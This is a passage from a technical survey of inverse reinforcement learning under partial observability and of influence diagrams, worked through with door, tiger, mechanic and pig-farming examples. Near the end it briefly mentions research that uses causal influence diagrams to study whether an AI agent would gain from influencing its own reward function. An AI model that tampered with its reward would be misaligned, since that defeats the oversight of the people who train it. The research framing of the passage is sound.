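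Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the latent CRF did. The comparison covered three agents in each of the six settings. The scores were plotted, but no average difference was given.

For an agent with a mobility of 0.2, the latent CRF wrongly treats a successful move as something the agent can choose by accepting a penalty of log 5, or 1.61. Two steps beside a companion, worth 1 each, would outweigh that penalty. From each agent's point of view, the other agents' moves are also part of the dynamics, so the model treats an agent as able to choose convenient moves for its opponents in the same way.

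Neither model generated the data, so neither had that advantage. But the simulated agents planned with the correct probabilities, and none acted as if it could choose the outcomes of chance events. The experiment shows that a model predicts such agents less well when it assumes they can choose these outcomes. It cannot show how people treat chance, and the latent CRF might do better at predicting gamblers who overestimate their chances of winning. The paper also scores the models only on their predictions and does not report how close the inferred utilities were to the true ones, although the simulation would have allowed this comparison.

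### When the choice makes no difference

If the dynamics are deterministic, joint and causal entropy select the same policy, since there is no chance outcome to add entropy. The latent CRF also agrees with maximum causal entropy, because each action leads to only one next state and there is nothing to average. The probability of each action then satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is log Z. Adding this up along a trajectory cancels every V except the first, so the probability of the trajectory is exp(total reward)/Z(s₁). When chance affects the next state, V(s′) becomes an average over possible next states. It no longer cancels against the value of the state that the agent actually reaches.

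Mai and colleagues note that the 2008 and 2010 methods are identical for deterministic dynamics, so the results on Pittsburgh taxi routes do not depend on which one is used. The difference mattered when McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended a method for inferring the constraints that experts respect. Earlier work had mostly assumed deterministic dynamics, and they used causal entropy to handle random dynamics.

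Even when the dynamics are deterministic, a random starting state causes a problem if the trajectory formula uses one normalising constant for all starts. The model then shifts probability towards starts with better prospects, as if the agent could also choose where to begin. A separate constant for each start avoids this.

Conditional entropy is an exception to this agreement, because in a deterministic environment it counts only choices between actions that lead to the same states.

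Maximizing joint entropy can also give the same policy as maximizing causal entropy when the dynamics are random. This happens if the next state is equally uncertain whatever the agent does, as in the helicopter experiment if the random disturbances have the same distribution in every state. The entropy of the states, which only the joint entropy includes, is then a constant and does not affect the choice of policy. The latent CRF would still give a different policy, because it gives extra weight to disturbances with good results.

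Maximizing any of the three entropies gives the same policy if the agent's actions do not affect the states, as with the commuter and the umbrella. Conditional entropy then equals causal entropy, and joint entropy exceeds both by a constant, which in the commuter example is the entropy of the weather.

Ordinary conditioning is the right choice when all the side information is known in advance. In the sentence "The old man the boats", only the later words show that "man" is a verb. A part-of-speech tagger has the whole sentence before it starts labeling, so it should use the later words to label the earlier ones. Causal conditioning gives the same result here if we treat the entire sentence as the first observation, since every label can then depend on all of it.

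If the two-road driver hears on the radio each morning where the back road will lead that day, the observer should condition the choice of road on the announcement, but still not on the place of arrival, which depends on the choice. If the driver takes the back road on half of the days when it leads to M and on 90 per cent of the days when it leads to N, the driver again takes it on 70 per cent of days overall. But the odds of taking it on the days when it leads to N are now nine to one, so v is log 9, or 2.20.

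## Agents that see only part of the state

A driver who learns each morning where the back road leads chooses differently from one who has to guess, so the observer needs to know what the driver knew. The methods so far assume that an agent sees the current state whenever it acts. But a mechanic cannot see at first which part of a car has failed, and a doctor sees the symptoms rather than the disease. Osa and colleagues distinguish this situation from one where the observer's record of the demonstrations is incomplete. This section covers agents that see only part of the relevant state, and it assumes that the observer knows everything they saw.

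### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. When action a leads to state s′, the agent receives observation o with probability P(o|s′,a). A policy gives the probability of each action given all the observations and actions so far, as in the definition that *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes from Sondik's 1971 work.

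An agent could react to its latest observation alone, but it would then behave the same way in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain how it can do better by keeping a belief state, b, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

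b′(s′) = P(o|s′,a) Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a),

where the sum runs over the previous state s. The sum predicts where the action has led, and P(o|s′,a) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and an agent has a sensor that indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. If the sensor indicates the left door, the agent's belief that the prize is there rises from 0.5 to 0.85. If a second, independent reading also indicates the left door, the belief rises to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225) ≈ 0.97. If the second reading indicates the right door instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

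Beliefs also change when the agent fails to see something. Kaelbling and her co-authors describe a corridor of four squares in which an agent can tell only whether it is on the third square, the goal. Each move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. At first, the agent is equally likely to be on any of the other three squares. It tries to move east twice and does not see the goal either time. It then assigns probability 0.736 to the square at the east end, 0.164 to the second square and 0.1 to the first.

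The belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the state, so an agent that knows its current belief gains nothing from remembering the history as well. The POMDP can therefore be treated as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, of which there are infinitely many.

### Causal entropy given observations

When the agent cannot see the state, its causal entropy should condition on the observations O^T instead:

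H(A^T||O^T) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | O₁,…,Oₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁).

Ziebart and colleagues maximise this quantity subject to feature matching, and tested the method on simulated vehicle repairs. The features may still depend on the hidden state, such as whether the battery is flat. The backward recursion, however, needs dynamics and features expressed in terms of what the agent knows, so they sum out the hidden state. For each history h of observations and actions, this gives the probability of the next observation, P(o′|h,a), and the expected features, E[φ|h,a]. The recursion is then

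log Z(h,a) = w·E[φ|h,a] + Σ P(o′|h,a) log Z(h,a,o′)

log Z(h) = log Σₐ Z(h,a)

π(a|h) = Z(h,a) / Z(h),

where the sum in the first line runs over next observations. This is the earlier solution with histories in place of states.

Observations have their own dynamics, but these are usually not Markov, because the probability of the next observation depends on earlier observations as well as the latest one. In the two-door example, the second reading agrees with the first with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If the first two readings agree, the third agrees with them with probability 0.83. If they disagree, the third is equally likely to indicate either door.

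The belief b can replace the history h throughout the recursion, because the expected features, E[φ|h,a] = Σ b(s)φ(s,a), and the probability of the next observation depend on the history only through the belief. If the features add up over steps, two histories that lead to the same belief at the same step therefore lead to the same action probabilities.

### Choosing between two doors

Let the reward be +1 for choosing the right door and −1 for the wrong one. After one reading, the door that the sensor names has an expected reward of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and the other door has −0.7. The agent therefore follows the sensor with probability

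exp(0.7) / [exp(0.7) + exp(−0.7)] = 0.80.

The agent finds the prize if it follows a correct reading or ignores a wrong one, which happens with probability 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71.

Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that the agent saw the prize before choosing. If the rewards are r and −r, an agent that sees the prize chooses the door with the prize with odds of exp(2r) to 1. The recorded odds are 0.71 to 0.29, so the observer infers that r = ½ log(0.71/0.29) = 0.45. The agent's true r is more than twice as large, because the observer has mistaken the sensor's errors for indifference to the prize. If the agent later gets a perfect sensor, it will find the prize 88 per cent of the time, but the observer would still predict 71 per cent.

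The recursion also gives a value to information. With no readings, log Z is log 2 = 0.69. One reading raises it to 0.92, so the first reading is worth 0.23. A second reading raises log Z to 1.08 if it agrees with the first and returns it to 0.69 if it disagrees. The average over these two cases is 0.98, so the second reading is worth 0.06.

If the agent has one reading and can take a second for free before choosing a door, it does so 52 per cent of the time. An optimal agent would gain nothing from the second reading, because no result would make it prefer the other door. The maximum causal entropy agent gains a little because it makes fewer random mistakes when it is confident. Kaelbling and her co-authors point out that a POMDP needs no special category for actions that gather information, since every action can both change the state and reveal something about it.

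### Whole histories or short memories

If the policy may use the whole history, the problem remains convex for the same reason as before, with observations in place of states. But the number of histories grows exponentially. With three possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are more than 60 million histories after ten steps.

Using beliefs reduces this number when many histories lead to the same belief. Ten readings of the two-door sensor can form 1,024 different sequences but lead to only 11 beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many more times the sensor named one door than the other. In other problems, nearly every history may lead to a different belief. Exact planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for all cases very probably does not exist.

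The alternative is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states. The current memory state and observation determine the probabilities of the actions and of the next memory state. A small controller is sometimes enough. In the tiger problem, a standard test case, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent receives 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for each time it listens. Listening indicates the tiger's position correctly with probability 0.85. The optimal policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard behind one door two more times than behind the other, which takes five memory states. If the accuracy falls to 0.65, the required lead is five. For some endless problems, no finite memory is enough.

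Limiting the memory makes the problem nonconvex. Suppose a driver passes two junctions that look the same and cannot remember the first on reaching the second. One policy is to always turn left, and another is to always turn right. The average of these two policies is to turn the same way twice, with left and right equally likely. The driver cannot do this without remembering the first turn, because choosing at even odds each time leads to two different turns half the time. An average of two permitted policies may therefore not be permitted, and a search can get stuck in a local maximum. For this reason, *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013), which uses gradient descent to find controllers, guarantees only a local optimum.

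### Linear programs and task specifications

Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues applied maximum causal entropy to policies with limited memory in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), and developed the method further in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*. Their method first pairs each state of the world with each memory state, which creates a larger process. A policy without memory in this larger process is equivalent to a policy with memory in the original one.

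Their main variables are the discounted numbers of visits to each state, μ(s), and to each pair of state and action, ν(s,a). If σ(a|o) is the probability of action a after observation o, these must satisfy

ν(s,a) = μ(s) Σ P(o|s) σ(a|o),

where the sum runs over observations. This equation ensures that the policy reacts to observations and not to hidden states. It multiplies one unknown, μ, by another, σ, which is what makes the problem nonconvex.

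For given reward weights, the method looks for a good policy by solving a series of linear programs. Each program replaces the product and the curved entropy term with linear approximations around the previous solution. The new solution may violate the approximate constraint at a heavy penalty, which ensures that the program can always be solved, but it may change each action probability only by a limited factor. The algorithm then computes the true numbers of visits under the new policy. If the true objective has improved, it accepts the policy and allows larger changes next time. Otherwise, it keeps the old policy and allows smaller changes. An outer loop adjusts the reward weights as before, but because the states are hidden, it estimates the demonstrated feature totals from the beliefs the demonstrator would have had.

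The learner can also receive a task specification in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about the order of events, such as "do not drive on gravel before reaching the goal". The policy must then satisfy the specification with at least a given probability.

In one experiment, an agent had to leave a maze of 14 squares while seeing only the walls next to it. It slipped on one move in ten. Some learners were given a specification that required the agent to avoid two bad squares with probability at least 0.9. A learner with neither memory nor a specification earned 57 per cent less reward when its demonstrator had seen the whole maze than when the demonstrator had also seen only part of it. The loss was 18 per cent with ten memory states and almost zero with a specification. The specification helped most when there were few demonstrations.

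*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* also compares its planning step with existing planners when the reward is known. In the maze, its policies earned 39.2 without memory, 45.0 with three memory states and 46.3 with ten. SARSOP, a planner that works with beliefs, earned 47.8 in a quarter of a second. The new method did better on larger problems. In a pursuit game with 2,081 states, it matched SARSOP's reward of 97.3 in 26 seconds, while SARSOP used the full hour allowed. With 36,361 states, the new method found a policy within the hour and SARSOP did not.

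The last experiment used a simulated ground robot in a village, with 3,350 states and 944 possible observations. The robot could see only four grid cells in each direction and identified the terrain correctly nine times in ten. In ten demonstrations, a human operator drove it to a destination, often across gravel, although the reward function used for scoring heavily penalised gravel. The learner also drove on gravel when it had no specification, but when given one to avoid gravel before the goal, it reached a target without touching gravel.

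In both the maze and the village, however, the specification required the learner to avoid something that the true reward penalised. The results therefore show that partly stating the goal can make up for misleading or scarce demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that the method can infer the goal from behaviour alone. The method also requires a correct model of the dynamics and the sensors.

### Entropy given states the agent cannot see

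Djeumou and his co-authors define causal entropy using the hidden states, H(A^T||S^T), although the agent sees only observations. This makes the entropy concave in μ and ν, but it also counts some of the sensor's errors as randomness in the agent's choices.

In the two-door example, the agent's choice has an entropy of 0.718 bits given the sensor reading and 0.867 bits given the position of the prize. The difference of 0.149 bits is I(A;O|S), the information the choice provides about the reading to someone who already knows where the prize is. The difference would be zero if the sensor were perfect.

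The extra entropy changes the inferred reward. Let c be the probability that the agent chooses the right door. If the rewards are r and −r, the objective with hidden-state entropy is

r(2c − 1) + h(c),

where h(c) is in nats. This is also the objective of an agent that can see the prize, except that the sensor prevents c from exceeding 0.85. An observer who uses it therefore infers a reward of 0.45 from the recorded behaviour, even with a correct model of the sensor. With the true reward of 1, the objective is largest when c is 0.88. Since the agent cannot reach this value, the best it can do is follow the sensor every time. An agent that maximises reward plus H(A^T||O^T) follows it only 80 per cent of the time.

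In this example, both entropies select the same policy once the success rate has to match the demonstrations. In longer tasks, they can select different policies. If an agent's actions depend on what it observes, the entropy of its actions given the hidden state tends to be higher where observations are unreliable. Maximising this entropy can therefore favour going to such places, much as maximising joint entropy favours the back road because its destination is uncertain.

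### Recovering rewards when the beliefs are known

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) addresses the problem without using entropy. It assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that the observer knows the dynamics and the sensor probabilities. The observer can then reconstruct the demonstrator's beliefs with Bayes' rule and has only the reward left to infer.

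The reward must make the demonstrator's policy at least as good as every alternative, but a POMDP has infinitely many policies. If the demonstrator's policy is a finite-state controller, Choi and Kim compare it only with controllers that differ from it slightly. The simplest version changes what happens at one memory state in every possible way, which requires 375 alternatives in the tiger problem. Another version changes the response to one observation at a time and requires 39. In the larger Heaven/Hell problem, the two versions require about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ and 3,260 alternatives. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that passing such a check at finitely many beliefs is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be optimal.

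Heaven/Hell also shows how easily an observer can mistake a search for information for a goal. The agent must choose between two places, heaven and hell, and can learn which is which by visiting a priest. The true reward is 1 for heaven and −1 for hell. The inferred reward gave 1 for every move the demonstrator made, including the moves towards the priest. It led to the same policy, but it would fail if the priest moved, because the agent would still be rewarded for going to his old location. When Choi and Kim restricted the reward to five features that separated heaven, hell and everything else, two of their three methods produced rewards that led to policies as good as the demonstrator's.

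Similar reward functions can lead to different behaviour. In the tiger problem, lowering the reward for the right door from 10 to 5.68 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Changing the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05 is a smaller change by the usual measure of distance, but the resulting policy earns 1.02 under the true reward instead of 1.93.

### Odd beliefs or odd goals

An agent may also have wrong beliefs about its sensor. Suppose the two-door agent thinks the sensor is right with probability p, and the rewards are r and −r. After one reading, the odds that the agent follows the sensor are exp[2r(2p − 1)] to 1. The observer can therefore infer only the product r(2p − 1), which is 0.7 if the agent follows the sensor 80 per cent of the time. All the combinations in the table fit this behaviour exactly.

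| Accuracy the agent believes in | Reward for the right door | Follows one reading | Follows two readings that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 80% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 1.40 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 3.50 | 80% | 94% |
| 0.15 | −1.00 | 80% | 87% |

An observer can tell most of these agents apart by their behaviour after two readings, because a second reading makes more difference to an agent that did not fully trust the first. But the agent in the last row, which wants to avoid the prize and thinks the sensor usually names the wrong door, behaves exactly like the agent in the second row however many readings it receives. The observer could tell these two apart by opening a door so that the agent can see the prize. The agent in the second row would then choose the prize 88 per cent of the time, and the agent in the last row 12 per cent.

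Inverse rational control infers an agent's beliefs and rewards together. It assumes that the agent acts rationally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The observer works out how agents with different models and rewards would behave, then chooses the combination of model and rewards that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends this approach to continuous movement. In the two-door example, choices after a single reading are equally likely under every row of the table, so the observer needs more varied data or a prior assumption to choose between the rows.

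Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, make such assumptions explicit. They divide behaviour into a rule that turns observations into beliefs and a rule that turns beliefs into actions. An agent can therefore update its beliefs in a biased way as well as choose badly. They stress that an observer can learn nothing useful about an agent's rewards or biases from its behaviour without assuming something about how it plans. The observer therefore fixes some parts of the model, such as the reward, and infers others, such as how optimistic the agent's beliefs are.

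An observer who knows an agent's reward may be able to infer its beliefs. For example, an agent with a known reward of 1 that follows the sensor 80 per cent of the time must think that the sensor is 85 per cent accurate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a general theorem of this kind by Richens and Everitt. If an agent learns which change someone has made to its environment, and can respond with a nearly optimal policy for a wide enough range of changes, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its reward. The approximation improves as the policies get closer to optimal.

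Knowing an agent's beliefs does not always determine its reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person who evaluates an AI system's behaviour from incomplete observations. Even if the observer knows how the person forms beliefs, several ways of valuing the actual events may lead to the same evaluations. For example, suppose the person gives an observation a score of 1 and thinks two courses of events are equally likely to have produced it. The two could be worth 1 each, or 2 and 0.

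Another approach is to observe the same agent in several environments. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this for stopping problems, in which an agent gathers observations until it is ready to decide. The observer does not need to know how accurate the agent's observations are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) adds that the method avoids solving a POMDP, which took most of the computing time in Choi and Kim's experiments with recorded trajectories.

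Behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, so *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers what the agent might do under every model that fits its behaviour. An agent that wants the prize and follows a single reading 80 per cent of the time could follow two agreeing readings anywhere from 80 to 94 per cent of the time. This forecast is less precise than one based on a single fitted model, but it does not depend on picking the right row of the table.

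Inferring beliefs and rewards together remains difficult when several agents interact. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers the rewards of interacting agents from recordings, leaves joint inference to future work. It first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour, then holds those beliefs fixed while it infers the rewards, so an error in the beliefs carries over into the rewards. If an observer estimated the two-door agent's trust in its sensor at 0.75 instead of 0.85, the inferred reward would be 1.4 instead of 1.

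## Influence diagrams for structured decisions

The two-door agent has one hidden fact, one sensor and one prize. A mechanic whose customer's car won't start must consider many parts that affect one another and choose among several tests and repairs. The backward recursion can handle this problem, but a long table of histories makes it hard to see which facts matter for which decisions. An influence diagram shows these connections as a graph. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention to the mid-1970s, when the diagrams took the place of awkward work with decision trees. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) explains that the aim was a formal description that computers could process and people without technical training could read.

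### Nodes and arrows

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. Chance nodes, usually drawn as ovals, represent uncertain quantities. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, represent choices. Utility nodes, often drawn as diamonds, represent what the decision maker values, and the total utility is their sum. The arrows never form a loop, and their meaning depends on where they lead:

- An arrow into a chance node means that its probabilities may depend on the node at the other end.
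- An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker knows the value at the other end when choosing.
- An arrow into a utility node means that the utility depends on the value at the other end.

In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter warns against reading the arrows into a decision as a list of everything it depends on. Someone choosing a holiday activity after hearing a weather forecast cares about the weather itself, but the arrow into the choice comes from the forecast because the weather is still unknown.

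The table describes a small diagram for a car that won't start because of either its battery or its starter motor. The mechanic can run a test before making a single repair attempt.

| Node | Type | Arrows from | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Chance | None | Battery (probability 0.6) or starter (0.4) |
| Test | Decision | None | Run or skip |
| Result | Chance | Fault, Test | Correct with probability 0.9; blank if there was no test |
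| Repair | Decision | Test, Result | Replace the battery or the starter |
| Test cost | Utility | Test | −0.5 if the mechanic runs the test |
| Car starts | Utility | Fault, Repair | 3 if the repair fixes the fault |

There is no arrow from Fault to Repair because the mechanic never sees the fault directly.

### Utilities as weights

Solving an influence diagram usually means finding the decisions with the highest expected utility. In the example, the mechanic should always run the test and replace whichever part it indicates. This fixes the car nine times in ten, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.2. Replacing the battery without a test gives only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

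In what Ziebart and colleagues call a maximum causal entropy influence diagram, each utility node contains features multiplied by weights. The example has two features, the number of tests and the number of cars fixed, with weights of −0.5 and 3. The utilities determine a probability distribution over decisions instead of a single best decision, as the rewards do in the earlier recursion.

### Reducing a diagram to a sequence

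Ziebart and colleagues can reduce a diagram with perfect recall to the sequential problem they had already solved. We first put the decisions in order and group the chance nodes by when the decision maker observes them. Shachter calls these groups decision windows. In the example, Result belongs to the window between Test and Repair, and Fault belongs to the last window, which contains everything the mechanic hasn't observed by the final decision.

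The next step is to check for perfect recall. At each decision, the mechanic must know everything they knew or did at earlier decisions, unless it has become irrelevant. Information is irrelevant if it would not help predict any utility that later decisions can affect, given what the mechanic still knows. In a Markov decision process, for example, the current state makes earlier states irrelevant, so the decision-maker can forget them. Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm finds irrelevant nodes from the arrows alone, in time proportional to the size of the diagram. The example passes this check because the mechanic knows, when choosing a repair, whether there was a test.

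We then sum out the chance nodes that no decision observes. Here this means averaging over the fault. The test indicates the battery with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

and the starter with probability 0.42. These are the dynamics of the side information. Averaging over the fault also gives the expected features. If the test indicates the battery, the battery is at fault with probability 0.54/0.58 = 0.93, so replacing it fixes 0.93 cars on average, while replacing the starter fixes 0.07. The reduced problem contains only tests, results and repairs.

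The last step is to run the backward recursion, starting with the repair.

| What the mechanic knows | Probability that the battery is at fault | Probability of replacing the battery | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.600 | 0.646 | 2.24 |
| Test indicates the battery | 0.931 | 0.930 | 2.87 |
| Test indicates the starter | 0.143 | 0.105 | 2.68 |

The average of log Z over the two test results is 0.58 × 2.87 + 0.42 × 2.68 = 2.79. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves 2.29, compared with 2.24 for skipping it. The mechanic therefore runs the test 51 per cent of the time, although an optimal mechanic would always run it.

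The test raises the mechanic's chance of fixing the car from 53 to 83 per cent, which is worth 0.91. It also makes the choice of repair more predictable, which lowers the entropy by 0.36 nats. The net gain of 0.55 is barely more than the test's cost of 0.5.

Over many cars, this mechanic tests 51 per cent and fixes 69 per cent. An observer who has these two averages and the diagram can recover both weights. But if the observer omits the arrow from Result to Repair, no weights can reproduce these averages, because a mechanic who doesn't know the result can fix at most 60 per cent of cars on average.

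### The vehicle-repair experiment

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a larger diagram of this kind, a network of vehicle faults that Heckerman and colleagues published in 1994. Each node represents a part that either works or doesn't, except for one that represents the battery's age. The probability that the battery has failed rises exponentially with its age. The other connections are deterministic, so a failure in any part causes the parts that depend on it to fail.

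At each step the mechanic can test a part, which reveals whether it works, or repair it, which may also restore the parts that depend on it. Each action has a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration, and the weights on these three features describe the mechanic's motives. An ideal mechanic would minimise the owner's expected cost, an overbooked one might minimise time, and a less ethical one might maximise profit.

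An observer can separate these motives only if the features vary independently enough. If profit were always 20 per cent of the owner's cost, a mechanic with a weight of −1 on cost and 0 on profit would behave exactly like one with weights of −2 and 5.

To generate the data, they fixed the weights and computed the expected future value of each action under the optimal policy. They added Gaussian noise to these values, and the simulated mechanic took the action with the highest noisy value. Every case began with an engine that failed to start and continued until the vehicle worked.

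Maximum causal entropy consistently predicted the mechanic's actions better than a Markov model that predicts each action in proportion to how often it has occurred before, even with about a tenth as much training data. Its error rate quickly fell to the lowest level that the randomness in the mechanic's choices allowed. The results appear only as curves, without numerical values.

The simulated mechanic did not choose exactly as the model of behaviour assumes, so the test allowed for some error in that model. But maximum causal entropy had the correct fault network and the right list of features, and the Markov model had neither. The experiment therefore shows how much it helps to know the structure of the problem, but not how much of the improvement came from maximising causal entropy, because it included no other method that used the fault network.

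Knowing the structure also helps an observer predict behaviour after a change. If the mechanic in the small example buys a tester that is always right, the recursion predicts that the share of cars tested will rise from 51 to 58 per cent. A model based on past frequencies would still predict 51 per cent until it had data from the new tester.

### Decisions without perfect recall

Perfect recall often fails when several people work together without sharing everything they know. Suppose two mechanics each fit one front tyre, choosing between brands A and B without seeing the other's choice. The reward is 3 if the tyres match and 0 otherwise. If the first mechanic chooses A with probability q, the second should choose it with odds of exp[3(2q − 1)] to 1, and the first should apply the same rule to the second's probability. Both mechanics follow the rule if they choose A with the same probability,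 which can be 7, 50 or 93 per cent.

Backward recursion can't be used to choose among these solutions, because it solves for the last decision first and here each decision depends on the other. If the second mechanic could see the first tyre, there would be only one solution. The first mechanic would choose each brand with equal probability, and the second would match it 95 per cent of the time.

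The inferred reward also becomes ambiguous. If two mechanics each choose brand A 93 per cent of the time, they may care about matching, or they may not care about matching and each value brand A 2.58 more than brand B. Their choices have exactly the same probabilities in both cases.

*Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) uses the name limited-memory influence diagrams (LIMIDs) for diagrams that do not assume perfect recall. In a LIMID, the arrows into a decision show exactly what the decision maker knows and takes into account. The paper's main example is a farmer who raises a pig for four months before selling it. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and a sick one for 300. A vet tests the pig for the disease in each of the first three months, and a 100-kroner injection makes illness less likely. The test is positive for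 80 per cent of sick pigs and negative for 90 per cent of healthy ones.

A farmer who keeps full records can base the third decision on three test results and two earlier treatments, which gives 32 possible situations. This farmer has 2⁴² deterministic strategies, or about 4.4 trillion. A farmer who knows only the pig's age and the latest test result has 64 strategies.

| Strategy | Expected income (kroner) |
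|---|---|
| Always treat | 586 |
| Never treat | 669 |
| Treat after every positive test | 718 |
| Best strategy without records | 727 |
| Best strategy with full records | 729 |

Without records, the best strategy is never to treat in the first month and to treat in the other two only if the test is positive. Forgetting costs the farmer only 2 kroner per pig, but it makes the best strategy harder to find. The likely health of a pig that tests positive in the third month depends on whether the farmer treated it earlier. Without records, the farmer can only estimate the chance of earlier treatment from the rules used in those months. The best rule for the third month may therefore depend on the earlier rules, but a backward pass chooses the third month's rule first.

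Lauritzen and Nilsson improve one decision rule at a time while holding the others fixed. They start with a farmer who treats at random and earns 644 kroner. Improving the rule for the third month raises this to 667, then improving the rule for the second month raises it to 690, and improving the rule for the first month raises it to 727. No further change to a single rule helps. In general, the method guarantees only a local maximum, since two changes together may help when neither does alone. In the tyre example, if both mechanics always fit brand A, neither gains by switching to B alone, even if B is slightly better.

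In this case they could check all 64 strategies and confirm that none earned more than 727 kroner. For larger problems, they suggest solving an easier diagram in which the decision maker knows more. If the farmer also knew the previous month's test, treatment and true state of health, the best strategy would earn 732 kroner. The strategy they found therefore earns at most 5 kroner less than the best strategy without records.

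Mauá et al. prove in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases probably does not exist. The problem remains NP-hard even if the graph is nearly a tree and each variable has only a few possible values. If variables can have any number of values, even finding a provably good approximation is intractable.

### Sufficient recall

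Some decision makers forget useful information without making the problem harder to solve. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) describes a condition for this called sufficient recall. One decision relies on another if changing the rule for the second can change which rule is best for the first. A relevance graph has an arrow for each such relation. An influence diagram has sufficient recall if, for every agent, the relevance graph of that agent's own decisions has no cycles. An algorithm can check this quickly from the arrows in the influence diagram, without the probabilities or utilities.

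Suppose a mechanic reads a diagnostic report in the morning and decides whether to phone the owner. In the afternoon, the mechanic chooses a repair, having forgotten both the report and the decision about the call. Recall is imperfect because the forgotten report would have helped. But if the call affects neither the car nor the value of fixing it, the best afternoon rule doesn't depend on what the mechanic did in the morning. The diagram therefore has sufficient recall, and we can solve the two decisions in order. The maximum causal entropy recursion also works, because the values at the later decision don't depend on the earlier rule.

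Milch and Koller give an example of what can go wrong without sufficient recall. A film star chooses between two restaurants on one night and again a week later, having forgotten the first choice by then. The star mainly wants to avoid a robot fan on the first night, but also gains something from choosing the same restaurant both times. The star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot doesn't.

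If the star always went to the sponsor's restaurant, the two choices would match and the robot still couldn't predict them. But following the sponsor on only one night brings no benefit, so an algorithm that examines one decision at a time may wrongly conclude that the sponsor is irrelevant. If the star remembered the first choice, they would no longer need the sponsor to make the choices match.

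### Causal influence diagrams

An ordinary influence diagram assumes that decisions affect what follows them, but the arrows between chance nodes need not represent causes. Shachter gives the example of a vehicle that needs a full tank to complete a mission. One diagram has arrows from the tank to the fuel gauge and to the mission. Another reverses the arrow between the tank and the gauge. Both can represent the same probabilities, but if the arrows represented causes, the second diagram would imply that someone could fill the tank by moving the needle on the gauge. Shachter calls a network causal if it remains valid when someone takes control of any chance node, which turns the node into a decision and removes the arrows into it.

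Maximum causal entropy doesn't require a causal diagram in this sense. In the repair example, we could reverse the arrow from Fault to Result and use the probabilities 0.58 and 0.93 directly. The recursion would give the same policy because the reduction already uses these numbers.

The two diagrams give different predictions if someone secretly rigs the tester so that it always indicates the battery. The mechanic still trusts the test and replaces the battery 93 per cent of the time. The original diagram correctly implies that rigging the tester has no effect on the fault, so the mechanic fixes 59 per cent of the tested cars. If we read the reversed diagram causally, rigging the tester makes the battery more likely to be at fault, and the predicted share of cars fixed is 87 per cent.

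In a causal influence diagram, the arrows between chance nodes must correctly represent the effects of interventions. Researchers use these diagrams to study the incentives of AI agents, for example whether an agent would benefit from influencing its own reward function. The answer depends on what would happen if the agent changed something, so a diagram that only reproduces the observed probabilities is not enough.

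*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) combines causal influence diagrams with maximum causal entropy to measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards a goal. The paper adapts algorithms from inverse reinforcement learning and tests them in small experiments on Markov decision processes. The measure works with a single utility function or a family of them. Any such measure could give a trivial result, because every policy maximises some utility function made to fit it. For example, a mechanic who replaces the battery in every car is perfectly successful at replacing batteries. The measure can avoid this by using only utilities that depend on variables other than the system's actions, such as whether the car starts.

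## Causal conditioning and Pearl's interventions

Ziebart and colleagues use the word "causal" in "causal entropy" only for the assumption that future states have no influence on earlier actions, and they recommend the principle of maximum causal entropy for any sequential data where this is reasonable. Influence diagrams need not show causes, and the maximum causal entropy recursion gives the same policy whether or not they do. Judea Pearl's theory of causality instead concerns what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. Causally conditioned probabilities give the effect of such a change only if no hidden variable influences both the actions and the states.

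### Structural models and the do-operator

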